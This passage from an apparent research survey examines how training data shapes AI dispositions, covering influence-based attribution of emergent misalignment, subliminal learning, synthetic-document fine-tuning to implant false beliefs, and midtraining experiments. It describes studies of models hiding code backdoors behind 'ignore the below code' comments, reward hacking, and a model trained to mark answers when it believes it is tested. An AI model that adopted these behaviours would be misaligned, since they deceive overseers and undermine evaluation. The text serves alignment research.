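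The scores that take less compute worked well when the training data resembled the trait, as dangerous medical advice resembles evil. They were unreliable on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not resemble evil, so a score based on resemblance misses it even if training on it affects the trait. For sycophancy, however, the projection difference performed best on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped.

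They also tried the methods on real data, conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applies a similar approach to production post-training data. According to Paulo and colleagues, it shows that filtering such data can effectively reduce misalignment.

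Because half of each test dataset was benign, much of the task was telling bad answers from normal ones. A classifier that reads the text could do that without attribution.

### Some harmful examples matter more than others

Paulo and colleagues removed this shortcut by using only bad advice. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, after which 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. For each change to the data, they trained twelve models, using four random initialisations and three orderings of the examples. Twelve models are enough to make a difference of a few percentage points credible.

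| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | barely changed |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the fifth that WildGuard scored as most harmful had no significant effect. The influence scores therefore captured something that the content classifier mostly did not detect.

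Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered the misalignment rate by only five points because the remaining data still contained enough bad advice to cause misalignment. A random 5% of the dataset produced as much misalignment as all of it, so the dataset contains many times more bad advice than is needed. Because of this overdetermination, the small drop doesn't show that the deleted examples hardly mattered. Training on separate tenths of the data shows the differences between examples better. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, the least influential tenth about 20 points lower, and the rate mostly followed the ranking in between.

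The highest- and lowest-ranked examples read differently. High-ranked answers tell a would-be web developer that certificates and projects don't matter, or advise a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Low-ranked answers are more often just mediocre, such as recommending a beginner's spreadsheet course to an experienced analyst. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

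Some of the difference in general misalignment may arise because the least influential examples teach the model less overall, including the narrow task of giving bad career advice, and not because the more influential ones have a special connection to malice. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything.

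In another test, Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made noticeably more mistakes. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more. Jiao and colleagues had found the same pattern with facts.

The ranking also depends on the model. All the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models became misaligned when trained on these datasets, but their scores for the same examples often differed. On car advice, most correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, while on career and educational advice some were negative. By comparison, two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Models from the same family did not always have similar scores. Scores from another model still helped somewhat in filtering Olmo's data, but Olmo's own scores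 generally worked better. A developer who computes scores on a smaller model to save money should therefore expect to lose some accuracy.

### Linking insecure code to harmful answers

Insecure code is a harder case than bad advice, where the training examples are fairly similar to the resulting behaviour. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers that models give after training on it. They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen and one on Mistral, and collected clearly harmful answers from each to questions unrelated to programming. They then used gradient similarity, with compressed gradients from the last four blocks of the network, to score 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure programming examples against those answers.

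The results are given as the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model computing the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The link is strong for Mistral and weak for Qwen. When Mistral's answers were the target, Qwen's gradients usually ranked the secure code higher, which is worse than guessing. The link also appeared only after fine-tuning, so a developer could not have used these scores as an advance warning.

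Reddy and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that attribution can recover the connection between narrow training data and broad harm. But the result could also arise because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, since a model's gradients on text it has trained on can differ systematically from its gradients on new text. Scoring insecure examples that the models had never seen would help distinguish these explanations. This part of the study also includes no retraining, so it does not show which insecure examples, if any, were more responsible than others.

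A second experiment did involve retraining. The researchers started with Tulu 3, a widely used post-training dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the fifth whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe replies. They fine-tuned several models on the rest, then attacked them with harmful requests followed by a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for a small Qwen model, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama and from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo. Removing a random fifth did not lower the rate for any model by more than a fraction of a percentage point. With three runs per condition, this is reasonable evidence that something in the selected fifth made the models easier to attack.

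It is harder to say what that was. The filter removed 39% and 41% of two safety-training subsets, about twice its overall rate. These subsets contain many harmful requests with refusals, so the scores probably reflected the topic again, and the filter removed some of the data that should protect a model. In one mathematics subset, the examples it removed contained Python error messages 1.71 times as often as those it kept. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive and propose testing them by removing only the examples with error messages and retraining.

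### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Once developers have identified suspect training examples, they must decide what to do with them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several options on the same examples. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They measured it by the average log-probability of declining to answer 300 such questions. Another model wrote the target replies, with instructions not to mention the question's topic, which should reduce matches based on topic alone.

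They took 64,000 examples from Tulu 3 and, for each of four models, used EK-FAC to estimate which 1,600 most promoted abstention and which 1,600 most discouraged it. In separate training runs, they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with either a standard refusal or a standard phrase agreeing to help.

The influence formula is supposed to predict the effects of deleting and doubling examples, but neither change worked reliably. Their effects were no more consistent than those of changing random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or selecting half or twice as many examples, did not fix this. Rewriting examples had much larger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training.

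| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten as refusals | Most promoting examples rewritten | Most discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also declined more questions they should have answered. In the last row, the share of justified refusals fell from 77% to 68% when the discouraging examples were rewritten.

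Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that can be used to change behaviour substantially, but that reweighting fails to exploit this potential. Their finding is useful for changing a model but much less useful for learning where a disposition came from, because a rewritten example is new data. If the selected questions were mostly unanswerable, attaching refusals to them would teach abstention very effectively, whatever the original answers had taught. The rewriting experiment therefore measures the effect of adding data. Deleting the original examples would test what they contributed, but deletion gave no clear result.

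This appears to conflict with the bad-advice study, in which deletion did follow the predictions. The datasets probably explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues deleted one example in five from a small dataset in which every example taught a similar lesson. Luo and colleagues deleted one in forty from a varied collection, where many of the remaining examples could have supported the same behaviour. An ordinary post-training dataset is more likely to resemble the second. Dohun Lee, J Rosser and colleagues also found, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), that selecting data by influence often has little advantage over selecting it at random.

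### Searching the pretraining data

Researchers can search pretraining data for the sources of a disposition, but they have mostly not checked the results by retraining, because it is expensive. In the best-known study, from 2023, Grosse and colleagues looked for the sequences that most increased the probability of a reply in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences mainly shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", while for one with 52 billion, they dealt with related themes, including the survival instinct and AI systems with humanlike emotions. Grosse and colleagues suggested that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data rather than carrying out a plan of its own.

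This was an early sign that science fiction and similar writing might shape how assistants behave. That remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the study is weak evidence about causes. It searched only part of the corpus and did not remove anything. It measured the log-probability of a single reply, which was about an AI system and its continued existence. Texts on those themes would tend to rank highly even if they only made the model better at discussing the subject. Comparing the refusal with a reply in which the assistant accepts being shut down would have cancelled some of that effect.

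More recent work starts from internal features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Clemens Vetter, David Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the persona features associated with emergent misalignment to pretraining documents. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, an instruction-and-response format, or phrasing typical of model-written text, seemed important for turning these features into misaligned behaviour. If so, a malicious document without that format or phrasing may not affect an assistant, and a search that considers only content would overrate it.

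This kind of retrieval shows that the finished model represents certain documents in terms of a certain feature, but not that it learned the feature from them. Someone who learned what a villain is from fairy tales will recognise one in a crime novel, and the books in which they recognise villains most easily might not include a single fairy tale. The search still gives an idea of what relevant material exists and how common it is, which helps in designing a filter for a pretraining ablation or choosing what kind of documents to add in an experiment that needs less compute.

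### Data with no visible connection to the trait

Reading the top-ranked examples is useful only if their meaning reveals what they teach, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread in the same way when the numbers came from a misaligned model, even though they had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

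The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start with the same parameters and the first is changed slightly, then training the second on the first's outputs, with a small enough step, cannot move the second further from the first, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers contain traces of how the first model's parameters changed, and those traces affect only a model with nearly the same parameters.

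A content classifier has nothing to detect in such data. An influence score might register the effect because it uses the model's own gradients, but a person reading the top-ranked examples would see only numbers and would probably dismiss them as noise. The same could happen with ordinary-looking conversations written by an earlier version of an assistant, which developers often use for training.

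One possible check is to fine-tune a model from another family on the same data. If the trait appears there too, the meaning of the data is probably responsible, because a subliminal effect should mostly vanish. But the absence of the trait would be inconclusive. In experiments by Kowal and colleagues, insecure code produced some misalignment in Qwen and none in Llama, even though the content of that data clearly matters.

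## Fine-tuning a finished model on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a finished model on new text of the kind suspected of causing the disposition, such as AI-written stories about deceptive AIs, whereas attribution searches the text the model has already trained on. At the rate estimated for Tice and colleagues' model, training on 20 million tokens would take about 45 minutes on a single H100.

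Researchers developed this method mainly to give models false beliefs. They wanted to build test models with known flaws, replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, or trick a misaligned model into revealing itself. Most of the evidence therefore concerns facts, and few experiments have tested where an existing disposition came from.

### Writing the documents

Most later work follows the procedure that Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One of the false claims they taught models was that cakes should bake at 450°F, with frozen butter in the batter.

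1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. Summarise it as a list of key facts, such as the oven temperature.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
4. Turn each type into several specific ideas for documents.
5. Write several documents for each idea, with the universe context in view.
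6. Have a model criticise and rewrite each document, removing placeholders and any statement of the true fact.
7. Train on the results with the next-token objective, as if they were additional pretraining data.

Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents for one epoch (a single pass through the data). Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also used 40,000 documents in *Believe It or Not*. According to *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), these were about 500 tokens long, which makes about 20 million tokens in total. Højmark and Scheurer reached the same total with 9,600 longer documents. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for one epoch. They varied the documents' type, style and length, and whether each one stated the fact outright, assumed it,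 mentioned it in passing or elaborated on it.

Teaching a behaviour can require more documents. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) generated 164,470 documents, or about 90 million tokens, from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. At this scale, the model writing the documents repeats itself. Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their data, and began supplying random names and a list of things to avoid.

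Realism seems to matter less than one might expect. When Wang and colleagues had their documents rewritten, other models rated the new versions as more consistent with the universe context but less realistic, and the new versions worked better. A bug exaggerated this benefit by keeping the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, and rewriting helped only modestly once the bug was fixed. Other results also suggest that realism matters less than expected. On the strictest test of belief, a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context did about as well as a million tokens of documents, and synthetic documents taught models about recent events as well as real news articles did. Training on more documents or for more epochs strengthened the belief.

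Slocum and colleagues found that training on diverse documents, rather than paraphrases of one description, was a key reason models applied a false fact to questions that did not mention it. Training only on paraphrases may make a model assert a claim without making it use the claim elsewhere.

### How deeply a model absorbs a claim

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used this law to solve physics problems, but when it had to choose between the true and false laws, described side by side, it chose the true one.

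Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. For the cake claim, a related task might be writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared synthetic documents with two alternatives. One was a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), chosen as the most convincing of 20. The other was a technique that edits the model's weights directly.

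Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use the false facts in related tasks, but the prompted model often gave them up when challenged. The model trained on documents usually kept them, even when told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In debates with another model, it sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. It gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the cubic law of gravity, more easily under scrutiny, and its activations distinguished these claims from true statements.

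Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. A technique for translating activations into words also produced terms like "false" and "wrong" far more often than when the prompt contained no such claim. These signs were mostly absent in models trained on documents about the same claim. But the training also made the models worse at telling real places and objects from invented ones, so changes in other behaviour might be a side effect of that confusion.

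One study aimed mainly to avoid a separate training run for every fact. Researchers trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tagged prompt, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model answered as if a new false fact were true, without citing the prompt, 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86% of the time. The resulting beliefs were weaker than those produced by training on documents about the specific fact, especially when a user pushed back. The technique might help researchers screen many hypotheses about what a model would do if it believed something, but it would not reproduce the effect of learning that thing from a corpus.

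How deeply a model believes a claim does not determine whether the claim changes its behaviour. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide backdoors in code and trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers ignore any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes used these comments to conceal its backdoors, although it almost always identified the claim as false when asked to consider it. Højmark and Scheurer more often saw the opposite, with models that could recall the new facts but did not act on them in tests.

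Documents worked better when they were closer to the test situation. If a test asked a model to restructure TypeScript code, a document about how European regulators like defensive programming might have no effect, while one about what those regulators require when restructuring TypeScript could change its behaviour. Pasting the test prompts in front of the documents worked best, although it badly damaged some models as assistants. These adjustments would be a mistake in an experiment on the origins of a disposition. Nobody wrote the original training data around the test, so a behaviour that appears only after such tailoring is weak evidence of what ordinary text would do.

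### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with unusual narrow training, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web pages and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false baking tips. When they added a model's difference back into its activations as it wrote, the text came to resemble the fine-tuning documents.

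A language model with access to this information was more than twice as good at guessing the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at guessing specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting, in which the model shifts towards one subject everywhere because every document is about it. A model trained only on documents about deceptive AI might drift towards that theme in any conversation. This could raise its score on a deception test even if ordinary training on the same material would not.

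Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. Slocum and colleagues added one ordinary web page for every synthetic document. They also put a special tag before each synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag, so that the model would associate the claim with the tag and mention the claim less elsewhere. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, to make the model mention the claim more readily. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the original training data. Minder and colleagues warn that models made this way may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

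### Documents about reward hacking

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested a disposition, reward hacking, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, without doing what the person who set the task wanted. The researchers wrote one set of documents claiming that Claude always reward hacks when it can and another claiming that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but did not demonstrate it, and both sets used words about reward hacking and machine learning at similar rates.

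They trained several pretrained models on 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second, for three epochs. The models then did tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. The prompts included examples of good behaviour because these were base models. The table gives the results for the two most capable models.

| Model | Measure | Before | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
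|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest | Reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Opposite claims moved the rate of reward hacking in opposite directions, so the claims themselves must have made some difference. The topic probably mattered too, since both sets of documents made the models reason more about reward. Hu and colleagues explain that some of the "never hacks" documents recommended following the user's wishes as the best way to earn reward, so they were not a purely neutral comparison.

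After simple reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the "always hacks" documents also made Haiku more deceptive and more likely to match its answers to a user's politics. More realistic post-training greatly weakened these effects, removing nearly all the increase in deception and leaving only slight increases in reward hacking, some of which may be due to chance. In another experiment, models were trained on the documents and then given supervised fine-tuning, after which the documents had little visible effect. The models were then trained on tasks that rewarded hacking. By the end, those trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward considerably more often. A text can evidently affect how a model responds to later training even when the text's effect seems to have gone.

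All these documents were about Claude, and a disposition may depend on whether a model applies a description to itself. Donnelly and colleagues wrote documents about the X100 series, a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe they are being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents, then on examples edited to reinforce the behaviour and remove discussion of it from the model's reasoning. On one multiple-choice safety test, the resulting model used the symbol in 0.5% of answers by default and in 18.9% when the system prompt identified it as an X100. On a general knowledge test it used the symbol about nine times in ten by default, so the label was not always necessary. Stories about fictional machines could likewise affect an assistant mainly when it treats itself as that kind of machine.

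### Documents compared with example conversations

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried two ways of giving Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits, adapting Anthropic methods described by Li and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues. One was to train it on documents, such as forum threads, emails and research papers, from a world in which Gemini has the traits. The other was to train it on conversations in which the assistant displays the traits without mentioning them. The team tested the trained models in unfamiliar situations, such as playing a therapist to a client with increasingly strong delusions, or using tools while under pressure to break rules.

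The example conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, though on some only mildly. The documents helped on most of the tests, and often added to the effect of the conversations. They were much better than conversations alone at teaching the model to list the traits when asked abstractly what it values. But the early document-trained models could recite the traits without reliably showing them, and the team needed weeks to get the documents to change behaviour at all. It did not test its changes separately to find which of them made the difference.

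A corpus full of predictions that AI will deceive people could teach a model to describe AI as deceptive without making it deceive anyone. Someone looking for the source of a disposition should therefore measure what the model does instead of asking it what it values.

The team also found that a pattern across a dataset can teach a model something that no single example does. They wrote conversations in which the assistant reasonably asked for clarification of vague requests, but there were so many that the model learned to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". A person reading suspicious examples one at a time would probably miss this kind of cause.

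### From a fine-tuning result to a claim about origins

Write $D$ for the pretraining corpus, $N$ for the natural text under suspicion, $P$ for post-training and $S$ for the synthetic documents, with arrows for the order of training. Fine-tuning a finished model measures the first of these differences, while a claim about origins concerns the second:

$$Y(D\to P\to S)-Y(D\to P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y(D\to P)-Y(D\setminus N\to P).$$

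They share only the existing model's score, and differ in the documents, when the model is trained on them, and the data around them.

Synthetic documents are far more concentrated in fine-tuning than they would be in pretraining. Forty thousand documents of 500 tokens each total 20 million tokens, which is 0.004% of a 500-billion-token corpus but all of a fine-tuning set. If the same documents were spread evenly through pretraining, an average batch of 8 million tokens, the size used for the larger Olmo 3 model, would contain 320 tokens of them, less than one document.

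Still, the original corpus may have contained more relevant text in total. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI removed about 47 billion tokens. If 1% of those came from writing about deceptive machines, that would be 470 million tokens, more than twenty times the synthetic set, but at about a thousandth of the concentration. Nobody knows how to compare the effects of concentrated and diluted text, so even a rough match in total tokens would not show that the two were equivalent.

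When fine-tuning produces the disposition, it shows that such content can produce it in this model under these conditions. This is useful to know because some suspected causes may have no effect. But natural text is rarely as consistent as documents written from a single description. A real corpus contains stories about deceptive machines and loyal ones, arguments about both, and much unrelated writing. Post-training also comes after the natural text and may suppress its effect. The model could also have acquired the disposition from something else first. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the documents raised a Haiku model's rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2% of responses. They do not explain the original 4.1%, some of which may come from harmless answers that the loosely worded criteria counted as hacking.

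When fine-tuning has no effect, the natural text may still be responsible for the disposition. The model may already have learned all it could from similar material, or the text may have mattered early in pretraining, by shaping how the model learned from later text. The synthetic documents may also be badly written, or the test may fail to reveal what the model learned from them. Hu and colleagues tested models of several sizes and found that the "always hacks" documents increased reward hacking in all but the second largest, an exception they could not explain. If they had tested only that model, they might have concluded that such documents have no effect on reward hacking.

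Reducing a disposition does not show where it came from either. Documents saying that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate of reward hacking, but this does not mean that the model reward hacked because its training data lacked such documents.

The method is better suited to comparing kinds of content. A researcher could train copies of one model, at the same stage, on equal amounts of fiction about deceptive machines, news reports about deceptive machines, and fiction about deceptive people. If only the first two had an effect, a more expensive follow-up experiment could focus on text about AI. The comparison would still depend on how well each set was written.

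### Starting from a base model or a finished assistant

Most experiments on beliefs start from a model that has completed post-training, because it can already hold a conversation and researchers can test it immediately. But training the model on documents can undo part of its post-training. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2 to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could trail off into random tokens or text resembling a document. Another model, Kimi K2.5, almost never did this. They also found lower scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following.

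Fine-tuning a finished model can damage its capabilities in ways that look like a change of disposition. Google DeepMind's team wanted its model to refuse harmful uses of tools, but after training from a post-trained checkpoint, the team had to work out whether the model was refusing or had forgotten how to use the tools. The team thinks starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, but did not run a controlled comparison.

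Starting from a base model also puts the synthetic documents before post-training, as the natural text was. This requires much more training, because each version then needs its own post-training. The effects are also likely to be smaller, as they were for Hu and colleagues. But if an effect disappears during post-training, that is still relevant evidence, because post-training may have suppressed the effect of similar natural text too.

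Fine-tuning the finished assistant is a reasonable way to test whether training on certain material now would change it. To explain a disposition that supposedly began in pretraining, researchers need at least to train a base model on the documents and then post-train it afresh. Preferably, they would add the documents before the base model is complete, as in midtraining.

### Controls

The difference between the model before and after fine-tuning includes the effect of the documents' message and several other effects. Separating these effects requires training more copies of the model in the same way on different data.

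| Training data for the comparison | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The same amount of ordinary text | The effect of further training in itself |
| Neutral documents on the same topic, in the same style | The topic from the claim |
| Documents making the opposite claim | A response to the claim from a general shift in behaviour |
| Several doses of the original documents | An effect that appears only at high doses from one that also appears at low doses |
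| The original documents mixed with ordinary text | A lasting lesson from a constant bias towards the subject |

Documents that make the opposite claim cannot replace neutral ones. Hu and colleagues had no neutral set, so their experiment does not show how much of the rise to 9.1% in their largest model came from the claim that Claude always hacks. If neutral articles about reward hacking had raised the rate to 8%, that claim would account for only 1.1 points of the rise, and the claim that Claude never hacks would have lowered the rate by 4.5 points relative to the neutral articles.

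It also helps to measure things that should stay the same. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs changed as expected, but so did beliefs that should have been unaffected. Unrelated beliefs were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter model. If a model's answers shift on everything, an increase in deception is weaker evidence of a specific effect. Each comparison also needs several training runs.

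To investigate where a disposition came from, the doses should include lower concentrations of synthetic documents as well as smaller numbers of them. Lowering the concentration makes the method compute-intensive. Keeping all 20 million tokens but diluting them to 1% of the training data requires 2 billion tokens, or about 72 H100 hours for Tice and colleagues' model. Diluting them to 0.1% requires 20 billion tokens and about 720 hours. At 0.004%, the experiment is as large as a full pretraining run.

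## Adding documents in midtraining or continued pretraining

Adding documents before post-training matches the original model's training history more closely than adding them afterward. Tice and colleagues did this and also trained from scratch with documents from the same collection, so their results show where the two methods agree.

### Four models trained from scratch

Tice and colleagues divided their test into two groups of questions. They based 2,671 questions on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents,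 so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices for four base models. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
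| Corpus with AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary corpus plus misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary corpus plus alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

Only the comparison between the filtered model and the ordinary model tests the effect of removing documents. It suggests that natural text about AI accounts for 14 of the 45 points, or 18 of the 40 on the held-out questions. The last two rows show the effect of adding documents. Adding the misalignment documents raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others, which would be weak evidence that stories about bad machines gave the ordinary model its disposition. Adding the alignment documents had a very large effect, but that does not show what caused the disposition.

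The filtered comparison has a weakness besides the breadth of the filter. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency of the models tested to choose an answer by its position. Because each question appears with its answers in both orders, that tendency pulls the average towards 50%. Part of the fall from 45% to 31% could therefore come from the filtered model's weaker position bias rather than from different leanings. Ignorance about AI is a less likely explanation, because the filtered model moved away from chance on the misalignment questions. It did move towards chance on personality questions, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system behaves.

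The effect of filtering also depends on the rest of the corpus. When both versions of the corpus included the alignment documents, the rates were 9.2% without filtering and 4.2% with it, a difference of 5 points instead of 14. Tice and colleagues give no rate for a model trained on the filtered corpus plus misalignment documents. Training one would show whether such documents can produce the disposition without natural text about AI.

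### The same documents added late

For the midtraining version, Tice and colleagues took the ordinary model at the end of pretraining and mixed 500 million tokens of synthetic documents into its 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the continued pretraining version, they trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, which included the same quantity of synthetic documents. Every model then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. These are the rates after post-training on the questions with matching documents, asked without a system prompt.

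| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misalignment | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Alignment | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
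| Alignment | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

In the base models, documents added later had a larger effect, even though there were only an eleventh as many. After post-training, the model given alignment documents in continued pretraining differed by only two points from the model given them throughout. That difference is small enough to be chance, since Tice and colleagues trained each model once. Adding the alignment documents in midtraining had a noticeably weaker effect, but in the same direction.

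Adding misalignment documents late, as a substitute for including them throughout training, had the opposite effect. Including them throughout left the assistant 8 points less misaligned than the ordinary one, while adding them late left it about 10 points more misaligned. The same reversal appeared on the held-out questions, where misalignment was 29.2% for the ordinary assistant, 19.0% with documents throughout, and 37.9% and 39.0% for the two late versions. It also appeared under all three system prompts tested. A researcher who had run only the late versions would have concluded that such documents make assistants more misaligned, which the full experiment contradicts.

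Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text, but they did not test this. Even before post-training, the model that had seen misalignment documents throughout became substantially less misaligned within the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of such documents in its data had not changed. They have no explanation for this. Midtraining also introduced a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which may have changed how the model handled this kind of test. The reversal rests on a single pretraining run, so it could be peculiar to that run, although a gap of 18 points between two assistants would be large for an effect of the random seed alone.

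### Timing, dose and concentration

The versions in the table differ in the quantity and concentration of synthetic data as well as in its timing, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding data early or late. The "throughout" models had eleven times as many synthetic tokens. The documents made up about 1% of the data in pretraining and midtraining but half of it in continued pretraining.

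The "throughout" and midtraining versions used the same midtraining mixture, so comparing them shows the effect of the extra 5 billion tokens in pretraining. With misalignment documents, the extra tokens lowered the base model's rate from 67.2% to 50.8%. The midtraining and continued pretraining versions used the same quantity of documents but differed in both timing and concentration. Neither comparison isolates timing, which would require putting the same documents, at the same concentration, into an early stretch of pretraining in one run and a late stretch in another.

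Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer by keeping the quantity fixed. They had a language model write short first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The comments judged each document by a written set of values, which they call a constitution. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another was trained on the same comments, attached to the same documents, only in midtraining. The model given the comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model given them late, which did no better than a model trained without them. Adding the comments late worked as well or slightly better for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

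The comments were still more concentrated in the late version, and each model was trained once. The gap on moral dilemmas also seems to depend on scale. It was only about 4 points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small pilot experiment could have missed it. The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations were written in the same manner as the comments. With ordinary conversations, the values from pretraining mostly did not show up in the assistant's choices.

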